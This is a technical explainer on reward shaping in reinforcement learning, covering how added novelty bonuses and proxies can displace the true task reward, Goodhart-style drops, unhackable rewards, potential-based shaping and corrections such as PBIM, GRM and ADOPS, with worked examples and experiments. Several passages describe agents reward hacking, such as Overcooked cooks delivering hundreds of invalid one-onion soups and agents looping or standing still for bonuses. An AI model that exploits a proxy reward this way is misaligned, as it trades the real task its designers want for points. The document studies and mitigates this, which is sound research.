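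*Goal Hijacking* makes this comparison for an agent with an endless supply of new places to visit, and recommends novelty bonuses that shrink with repeated visits so that their total is finite. A shrinking bonus does not always have a finite total. The 1/√N bonus adds up to about 19 points over 100 visits to a state and about 199 over 10,000, and keeps growing without limit. With discounting, the current size of the bonus matters more than the total. As a rough guide, for R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a 1/√N bonus stays above 0.01 for the first 10,000 visits if its weight is 1, but for only the first 100 if its weight is 0.1.

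Imitation learning has a similar problem. In one method, a neural network compares the agent's actions with an expert's and supplies the reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal network that gives a reward of R for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the end can finish and collect R once more, or it can step back for no reward, step forward again for R, and repeat. With γ = 0.99, this loop is worth about 50R. The loop is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62.

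Penalties have the opposite effect. The distance penalty that Wu and colleagues use is about 2.8 before weighting, even at the goal, so the agent receives a penalty of at least that size at every step. This constant part lowers every policy's return equally if the task never ends, but favours policies that end the episode sooner if the task can end. That helps when success is the only way to end the episode, but when failure also ends it, the agent may get the highest return by failing quickly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate this effect from the guidance the distance provides.

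When a task repeats within a fixed-length episode, the useful comparison is points per unit of time. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) examines an Overcooked layout, Forced Coordination, in which neither cook can serve a soup alone. The standard reward gives 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one that does not follow the recipe. In 150 evaluation episodes, the trained cooks delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

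Distraction is probably a better explanation than a changed optimum, if the rewards here were similar to the values given earlier for Overcooked. With those values, a valid soup brings 34 points in all and a one-onion soup brings 8. The one-onion policy would have the higher mixed return only if valid soups took more than four times as long to make, which seems unlikely when cooking alone takes 20 steps. The cooks had probably settled on an easy source of points before they discovered a better one. The attempted repair also fits this explanation, because the cooks earned nothing at all once penalties removed the incentive to make invalid soups. The final version also paid 4 points for starting a valid soup, and kept the 5 points for picking one up.

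### When absolute scale matters

Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best. Wu and colleagues point out that a ratio of 1 does not mean an even balance, because the two rewards may be on different scales. But learning agents rarely follow the best policy exactly. Many choose actions partly at random to keep exploring, and for them the size of the rewards also matters.

Softmax, a common rule for random choice, gives each option a probability proportional to e^(value/α), where α is the temperature. When the temperature is high, the choice is nearly even. When it is near zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the highest value.

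Suppose the choice is between coordination and miscoordination, at λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 5. The mixed returns are 15 and 10, so the probability of coordination is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The expected extrinsic return is 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 10, or about 4.6, although coordination is still the best policy and would earn 10. Without bonuses, the same rule yields 9.6, so randomness alone causes little of the loss. Most of it comes from the bonuses, which narrow the gap between the options from 20 points to 5.

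| λ | Extrinsic return, best policy | Extrinsic return, softmax at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 2/3 | 10 or −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −7.6 |

If the designer multiplies both weights by ten, λ is still 0.5, but the gap grows to 50 points and the expected extrinsic return rises to almost exactly 10. If the designer divides both weights by ten instead, the gap shrinks to half a point and the return falls to 0.5.

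The temperature α works like the weight of a third reward term. For a single decision, softmax maximises expected reward plus α times entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. Scaling the extrinsic and intrinsic terms together changes their size relative to the entropy term. For a softmax agent, the loss starts as soon as the bonus weight λ is above zero and grows smoothly as λ increases.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

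Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why the true return can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. They found such a drop in 19.3% of cases in an experiment where each proxy was a blend (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ of the true reward R₀ and a second reward R₁. This is a mixed reward with λ = t/(1 − t), so an even blend has λ = 1. They tried ten blends for each pair of rewards.

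They calculated policies directly from a full description of each environment instead of training agents by trial and error, so poor exploration cannot explain their drops. They varied a temperature like the one above to move from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best policy for the blended reward. In every drop, the final policy did worse on the true task than an earlier one, so the blend had changed the optimum.

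One way to describe a policy is to count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later occasions. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If each policy's list of counts is a point in space, the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction.

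Suppose training begins at a random policy inside the solid and moves it in whatever direction raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. Then the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action is zero, and has to turn and run along it. The proxy return still rises, but the true return falls if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. The path turns again at each new face, and the true return may start to fall there too.

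Raising λ turns the direction of the mixed reward away from the extrinsic reward and towards the intrinsic one. The farthest corner in that direction stays the same until λ reaches the switching weight, then changes all at once.

Karwowski and colleagues found larger drops when the proxy was farther from the true reward (a correlation of 0.29), and the peak tended to come earlier. Drops were slightly smaller for agents with a low discount factor, although the correlation was only 0.07. This agrees with the fact that repeated bonuses add up to less when future rewards count for less.

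They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the unknown true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Beyond that point, at least one reward within the angle θ would begin to fall. In their tests the rule prevented every drop, but it also gave up true reward because it stops for the worst candidate, even if most of the others would have kept rising. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random networks of states to 44% in a grid with a cliff. The median loss in the random networks was about 0.1%, so a minority of large losses produced most of that average.

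A designer who has added a bonus to a known extrinsic reward is in a better position, because they can measure the extrinsic return during training and keep the best policy so far. The rule is meant for cases where the true reward is impossible or too expensive to measure.

Commenting on a summary that Karwowski and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth objected that famous failures, such as the bounty on cobras, occur because the proxy is nowhere near the goal once behaviour changes, not because it is a slightly inaccurate approximation. If a proxy is within some small error of the true goal everywhere, optimising it loses at most twice that error. One of the researchers replied that their angle, θ, weights all state-action pairs equally, so two rewards can look close on the behaviour seen so far and still be far apart by this measure. The objection is a fair criticism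 of the stopping rule, because θ is hard to estimate from familiar behaviour, but it does not affect the explanation of why the drops happen.

Another reader suspected that the rule would stop too early to be useful. An agent that learns to run to the right in a Mario game also becomes more likely to fall into the first pit, so the rule might have to allow for a true reward that favours falling into pits. Another commenter answered that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The commenters did not settle how to obtain a reliable limit.

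Later work has mostly changed how to measure closeness. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as earning less true reward than the base policy. This definition misses some cases of displacement, since an agent can beat human drivers and still do worse than it would have without a bonus. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward consistent with the correlation, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward cannot lead to a policy worse than the base one.

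The agent's capability matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a designer can choose an imperfect proxy that improves results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops earlier theories' assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the goal. This makes it more relevant to bonuses, because an agent's actions determine both its bonuses and its results.

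### Rewards that can never conflict

The surest protection would be a mixed reward that never prefers a policy that is worse at the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines two rewards as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward does not count as a conflict.

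Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. When the rooms differ in value, a proxy that gives 1 point for each can be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, it causes no conflict. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

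These safe cases depend on the robot having only two options for each room, cleaning it or not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent can randomize its choices with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on returns being sums of counts times rewards. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Such a change is still possible among nearly optimal policies, so considering only those does not help.

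The theorem implies that a mixed reward that still varies between policies can avoid every conflict with the extrinsic reward only if the two rank all policies in the same order. Because returns are linear, the bonus return must then be a constant, or a constant plus a multiple of the extrinsic return. A multiple of the extrinsic return gives the agent no new guidance, so the useful option is a bonus that adds the same total to every policy.

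The coordination game shows how strict this standard is. Among the three plain outcomes, the lowest switching weight is 0.475, where miscoordination overtakes the safe choice. Between 0.475 and two thirds, the mixed and extrinsic rewards are hackable because they rank those two outcomes differently, even though coordination is still best under both.

If the agents may randomise, a conflict arises at much lower weights. Suppose they go to the coordination state and match 94% of the time. Their expected extrinsic return is 8.8, below the safe 9, but they collect 11.8 in bonuses. Even at λ = 0.02, their mixed return is 9.04, which is higher than the safe choice's. For any positive weight, a matching rate just far enough below 95% produces a conflict, though the extrinsic loss shrinks as the rate approaches 95%.

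Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts differences of any size and policies that no learner is likely to find. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem rules out complete safety for most bonuses, but it does not show that a given weight is too high.

### Conditions for displacement

An added term changes the optimum when both of these conditions hold:

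- **There is a conflict.** For every policy that is best at the task, some other policy has a lower extrinsic return and a higher intrinsic return.
- **The weight is high enough.** λ exceeds the switching weight at which the last of the best task policies loses to a worse one. For a bonus that the agent can collect at every step by staying away from a final reward, this means that the weighted bonus exceeds (1 − γ)R.

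Displacement also requires the agent to find a policy that trades extrinsic return for intrinsic reward, or to move far enough towards one to lose extrinsic return. A weak learner may never do either, so longer training or a better algorithm can lower extrinsic return.

If the weight is below the switch, displacement can still occur as distraction:

- **The gap is small compared with the randomness.** The bonus brings the mixed returns of good and bad policies close together, so an agent that chooses partly at random often takes the bad one.
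- **The agent settles too early.** It learns an easy source of bonuses and stops exploring before it discovers the policy with the higher mixed return.

The weight condition is the hardest to check. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) would require the trained policy to earn as much extrinsic return as the best policy for the task, but notes that this best return is unknown. The switching weight depends on that return and on the returns of every policy that might exploit the bonus. Even if a designer knows the best task policy, each exploit they discover only sets an upper limit on the safe weight, and an undiscovered exploit may make that limit lower.

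## Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who cannot find the weight at which a bonus changes the best policy can look for a bonus that adds the same total to every policy, which leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. Potential-based terms do this but still vary from step to step, so they can indicate which steps are good.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

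F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the extrinsic reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses as the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After N steps the sum is

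γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The argument also works from any later state. The value of action a in state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change which action is best. Klassen notes that values shift this way under every policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls 1 point short of the best without the bonus therefore falls 1 point short with it, and the mixed reward is unhackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined. Multiplying F by a weight λ gives another potential-based term, with potential λΦ, so no weight is high enough to change the best policy.

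### Loops

Suppose states A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are:

| Step | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.9702 |
| C to A | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.9602 |
| Whole loop | | 0 |

The step back to A costs exactly what the first two steps earned, so the agent gains nothing however often it repeats the loop.

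The same change fixes the bicycle example. Klassen gives the four stops potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. Each step forward between stops still earns 3 points, but a step back now loses 3. From the second stop, riding on is still worth 104 points, while the value of going back first drops from 105 to 102.

The loop through A, B and C comes to exactly zero because it starts where Φ is zero. Starting from B, the same loop is worth γ³ − 1, or about −0.03. If potentials are negative, a loop can earn a small bonus. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore corrects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. The theorem instead guarantees that no policy gains an advantage over the others by looping.

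Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent stands ten squares away. Each step it spends standing still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points. The discounted total is 10 whether it stands there forever or walks to the goal, where Φ is zero. Standing still therefore has no advantage over the whole run, but the agent cannot learn this from only a few steps.

### Safe terms of other kinds

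Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added term that is not potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Readers sometimes overlook this condition and conclude that only potential-based terms are safe.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a term is not potential-based, its bonuses can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. In some environments, the route with the larger total will earn less task reward, but by less than the difference in bonuses, so the term will change the best policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule this out.

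A designer who knows the environment can also use some terms that are not potential-based. On the four-stop bicycle course, for example, a bonus of 1 point for each step in the right direction is safe because it is below the 2-point threshold calculated earlier. Without a penalty for each step, the same bonus would keep the bicycle from ever reaching the goal.

Forbes and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler case, a bonus equal to the extrinsic reward. This bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it cannot be written as a potential-based term in any environment where actions affect the return. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

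### The end of an episode

If an episode ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer shrinks to zero. It depends on the final state, which the agent can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing, and entering the second earns 100 points. The first has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of zero. With the shaping bonus, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

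The problem can also arise with a less odd potential. The usual Overcooked bonuses become potential-based if Φ counts 3 for each onion in a pot, 14 for each cooked soup in a cook's hands or on a worktop, and nothing for a delivered soup. The team then loses the 14 points it earned on a soup when it delivers it. Without discounting, a team that cooks and delivers five soups has a mixed return of 100. A team that cooks nine, delivers three and leaves six on worktops has a higher mixed return of 144, made up of 60 points for deliveries and 6 × 14 = 84 in bonuses it still holds.

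Grześ shows that the solution is to set Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The hoarding team then loses its 84 points on the last step and finishes with 60. The same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode. If the agent passes through that state in the middle of another episode, the state keeps its normal potential. An earlier suggestion to give no bonus on the final step only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

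### A potential as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how a potential affects Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

One such learner receives the potential-based bonus and starts with zeros in its table. Another receives no bonus, but its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in state s. Suppose both move from a state with a potential of 1 to a state with a potential of 2 and receive no task reward. With γ = 0.99, the first learner's error is the bonus alone, 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. The second learner's estimate is 1 for the first state and 2 for the next, so its error is also 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Both raise their estimates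 by the same amount, so their tables still differ by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves by induction that this difference stays the same as long as both learners have the same experiences.

The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in a state. This condition holds for always taking the highest-valued action, for doing so with occasional random moves, and for softmax.

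A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent gradually revises from experience. The ideal guess is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. As Klassen points out, the best value in the shaped task would then be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. A bad guess cannot change the best policy, but it can slow the search for it. Wiewiora cites earlier work finding that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time needed to reach it even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment involves no chance, the growth is only polynomial.

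The theorem thus excludes a changed optimum but not distraction, which is the likely problem in the four-room map of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues.

Designers rarely know the ideal potential, so in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. For learners that store values in a table, they prove that training converges and preserves the order of actions if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. On 40 Atari games, where a neural network replaces the table, the best overall results came from an η of about 2, far outside the range that the proof covers.

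Neural networks also break Wiewiora's equivalence, at least in its exact form. Adding a constant to Φ does not change the ranking of policies, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably affects how well potential-based terms work in deep reinforcement learning.

### Repaying a novelty bonus

A novelty bonus does not fit the theorem as it stands, because the bonus for a given state falls as the agent becomes familiar with it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change over time, as long as the value used when the agent enters a state is also used when it leaves. But applying this result to a novelty bonus still requires finding a potential that produces the bonus.

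Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, noticed that any sequence of bonuses almost has the potential-based form, γΦ(next) − Φ(current). Let U_t be the discounted sum of bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which has exactly this form if Φ at step t is −U_t. The designer doesn't have to know U_t, because the agent needs only the bonus itself, with a correction at the end of the episode.

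Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step. On that step, in place of a bonus, the agent loses

(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹

where F₀, F₁ and so on are the bonuses it has received and N is the number of steps in the episode. Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ works like interest on a loan. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two. It has then collected 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in discounted terms. The repayment on the third step is 1.9/0.81, or about 2.35, which is worth exactly 1.9 when discounted back to the start.

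Later penalties fully cancel each new bonus, so at any point in the episode, the agent's future intrinsic return depends only on past bonuses that have not yet been cancelled. Its next action cannot change those bonuses. This step of the proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Curiosity and random-network bonuses satisfy this assumption, but "empowerment" bonuses generally don't, because they score a state partly by what the agent could go on to do there.

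A bonus that is later deducted in full can still help, because the deduction comes long after the bonus and the agent takes time to learn about it. Until then, the agent explores as if it would keep the bonus. The method therefore depends on the agent discovering the task reward before it learns about the deduction.

A large penalty at the end can also teach the agent that states late in the episode are bad, when one of them may be the goal. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues reduce this bias with a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus. They tested both versions in a small maze with a key, a door and a goal, where an episode can last at most 640 steps. With the largest of three bonus weights, the results were:

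| Training | Steps of training until the agent settled | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | never | 634.7 |
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |

PBIM without normalisation has the same guarantee as normalised PBIM but did no better than no bonus. With the smallest weight and a lower discount factor, the uncorrected bonus was fastest, taking 1.46 million steps against 1.67 million for normalised PBIM. The researchers suggest that in an easy task the agent can learn that the bonus is later subtracted before it has solved the task, and then ignores the bonus too soon. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

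*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) generalises the idea as generalised reward matching (GRM). The designer chooses what fraction of each bonus to subtract from the agent's reward at each step. The best policies stay the same if the fractions for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode and no part of it is subtracted before the agent receives it. The researchers prove that the schedules meeting these conditions cover every potential-based term that preserves the best policies.

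The simplest schedule cancels each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0, each bonus cancels immediately and the agent learns from the task reward alone. If D is at least as long as the episode, the method is the same as PBIM. With D = 1 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 1.01 on the following step. The agent's net bonus on a step is then positive only if the new situation is more novel than the last one.

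### Fading out and selective correction

Repayment cancels the bonus within each episode, while policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, steadily reduces it from full strength to zero over the course of training, much as Carroll and colleagues did with their cooking bonuses. The agent then learns from the extrinsic reward alone, so the best policies are those that maximize that reward. It needs enough training without the bonus to correct any bad habits, but lengthening this period leaves less time to benefit from the bonus.

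Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), from the 2025 paper by Forbes and colleagues, changes the intrinsic bonus only where it would alter the agent's preference. The agent keeps separate estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic return. For each action, ADOPS compares the estimated extrinsic return with the current policy's average in that state, then does the same for the mixed return.

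- If the action is worse than average at the task but the bonus makes it look at least as good, the method lowers the bonus until the mixed return is just below average.
- If the action is at least as good as average at the task but the bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus until the mixed return equals the average.
- Otherwise the bonus stays as it is.

Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can take three actions. It dances with a skull half the time, heads for a key the other half, and never waits.

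| Action | Extrinsic return | Intrinsic return | Mixed return | Correction | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance with the skull | 9 | 6 | 15 | just over −1 | just under 14 |
| Head for the key | 11 | 2 | 13 | +1 | 14 |
| Wait | 9 | 4 | 13 | none | 13 |
| Average of current policy | 10 | 4 | 14 | | |

Before the ADOPS correction, the agent would prefer dancing, but afterwards it slightly prefers the key. The actions still have different intrinsic returns, which no potential-based term allows. ADOPS also works in tasks without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

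The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies also requires training to end in a "stable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a second policy that the agent would prefer under any mixture of the two. The researchers argue that any competent algorithm would find such a small improvement. The main proof also assumes that the agent knows the exact returns of its current policy. For estimated returns, the researchers also assume that errors stay within a limit and that the underlying learning algorithm converges.

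These are strong assumptions for a neural network in a game where rewards are rare. Even when they hold, the correction only guarantees that the algorithm converges no worse with the bonus than it would on the extrinsic reward alone, and in Montezuma's Revenge that reward alone teaches an agent very little. The correction also depends on accurate estimates. Before the agent has found any task reward, all actions look equally good for the task, so the method raises the least novel ones to the average and makes the bonus less informative.

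For this reason, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a variant that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction during training, once the estimates have improved.

### The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge

In the 2025 paper, Forbes and colleagues compared all four methods on Montezuma's Revenge, with the random-network bonus as the starting point. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if two methods were equally good.

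| Method | Runs | Final game score compared with the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected bonus | 20 | |
| PBIM, either version | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM, normalised, delay of one step | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, not normalised, delay of one step | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |

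The PBIM agents learned almost immediately to stand still and never collected a point. Each version was run only once, which would normally be weak evidence, but the formula makes the cause clear. The penalty that cancels earlier bonuses at the end of an episode grows exponentially with the episode's length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus from the start of an episode of N = 1,000 steps grows by a factor of 1/γᴺ, or about 23,000, by the end. Episodes here could last 4,500 steps, which gives a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹, and the researchers observed penalties of roughly that size. In the small maze, with a limit of 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the factor was at most about 25.

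The penalty is no larger than the bonuses it cancels when it is discounted back to the start of the episode. But the agent also has to estimate the value of states near the end, where the penalty is hardly discounted. Estimation errors as large as the penalty there overwhelm everything else the network has learned.

GRM can avoid the explosion with a short delay. In trials with one run per setting, shorter delays consistently did better, and a one-step delay did best. However, a one-step delay leaves the bonus very little time to guide the agent before GRM subtracts it, which may be why GRM still did worse than the uncorrected bonus.

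PIES did well at first. The researchers had set the bonus to reach zero halfway through training, and as that point approached, performance fell rapidly and never recovered. The extrinsic reward alone was not enough for the agent to keep what it had learned. The researchers think the early gains had nothing to do with preserving the best policy. The original bonus weight was probably too high, and PIES happened to pass through better weights as it reduced the bonus to zero. A version of ADOPES that started with half the weight learned faster than their other methods, which supports this explanation.

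All three versions of ADOPS clearly beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The advantage over the uncorrected bonus is less certain. Its p-value of 0.038 is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and comparing three versions with the same baseline raises the chance that one would pass by luck. The comparison also covers only one game. The evidence against repayment in long episodes is stronger because it does not depend on statistics.

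Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review lists the formal guarantees in this area, the newest from 2025. Besides ADOPS, they include a result by Lidayan and colleagues on potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state. If such a potential can only rise and has an upper limit, the policy that is best under the mixed reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best extrinsic return. For example, if Φ is the number of squares the agent has ever visited, the agent earns no more intrinsic reward once it has visited them all.

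Bahrpeyma warns that algorithms that store old steps and learn from them again later can lose the guarantee. The terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left. Updating both restores the cancellation, but the agent's reward then changes slightly after each update.

### A running robot

Robot designers usually know what good movement looks like, so they can write a potential by hand. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run and turn at commanded speeds. They added three reward terms for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres, and holding the leg joints in a regular position. One version gave the robot these rewards directly at every step, while the other used them as potentials,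 so the robot earned reward only for improving.

With carefully tuned weights, the choice made little difference to the average result. The potential-based version reached a slightly higher return on the other rewards (speed, smoothness and avoiding falls), and reached it slightly sooner. Its results also varied less across ten runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct version and 2.025 with none of the three terms.

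The two versions differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based version performed about the same at every weight. In the direct version, high weights made the robot run worse because it pursued the added term instead. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, since a runner naturally leans into turns and rocks back and forth. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the specified height, while the potential-based version let it rise to 0.639.

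These results do not test the exact theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the discount factor in the potential-based term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learning algorithm still discounted rewards with γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. How much it gives up follows from rewriting the term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

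The part in brackets is an exact potential-based term, which cannot change the best policy. The rest is a direct reward for being in a good state, at one hundredth of the potential's weight. This reward can change the best policy if its weight is high enough, but multiplying the potential by ten raises it only to a tenth of the potential's original weight. This probably explains much of the robot's tolerance for badly chosen weights.

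## Added terms in teams that share one reward

A potential-based term can slow a single agent's learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. In a team, each agent's best policy depends on what its teammates do. The term can therefore do lasting harm by leading the team to settle on a poor combination of policies that no agent has a reason to change on its own.

### Several stable outcomes

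A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. When agents receive only a team reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, since no change can increase any agent's reward. But there may be worse equilibria too.

The coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko used has three equilibria. In two, both agents go to the coordination state and choose the same action, a or b, for 10 points. In the third, they take the safe 9 points. Mismatched actions lose 10 points and are not an equilibrium, because the first agent can switch to the safe state. If the agents match with probability m, the coordination state yields 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10 points on average. This exceeds 9 only when m is above 95%, so the safe choice is stable below that.

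Agents in a team often learn separately, each treating the others as part of its environment. Each agent's environment therefore seems to keep changing, because the same action in the same state has different results as its teammates learn. A reward term added for only one agent affects the whole team, because it changes how that agent acts and therefore what its teammates experience and learn, even if nothing is added to their own rewards.

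### What potential-based terms preserve

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based terms leave the equilibria of a game unchanged, however many of the agents receive one. When the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the remaining agent faces a one-agent problem, in which the term shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. So if no agent could increase its return by changing only its own policy before the terms were added, none can afterward.

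Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) reached the same result with a different proof in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They also proved a converse like the one for single agents: if a term is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria. Each agent can have its own potential, as long as that potential is zero in any state where the episode ends.

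The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that Wiewiora's equivalence also holds with several learners, so a potential still acts as an initial guess about how good each state is. A single agent that stores its estimates in a table will eventually correct a bad guess. In a team, the guess affects the agent's early actions, which affect what its teammates learn. By the time the agent has corrected its guess, the team may have settled on a different equilibrium, where no agent can increase the return by changing only its own policy, even with further training. A distraction that would only delay a single agent can therefore permanently lower a team's return.

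The influence of one agent's added term on another agent can also be helpful. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) in which one agent with a potential-based term led another agent without one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

### The coordination game in training

Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on the coordination game for 100,000 episodes and repeated each version 100 times. The helpful potential was 5 for the starting state, 10 for the coordination state, 15 for the state that follows a match, and zero elsewhere. The misleading potential moved the 15 to the state that follows a mismatch. Another version used the bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 described earlier, which are not potential-based.

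| Added term | Best joint policy reached | What the other teams did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | safe choice |
| Helpful potential | 100% | |
| Misleading potential | 0% | safe choice |
| Bonuses that are not potential-based | 0% | miscoordinated |

The helpful potential also sped up learning. After 2,000 episodes, teams with it were already more likely to play the best joint policy than teams without it were at any point in training.

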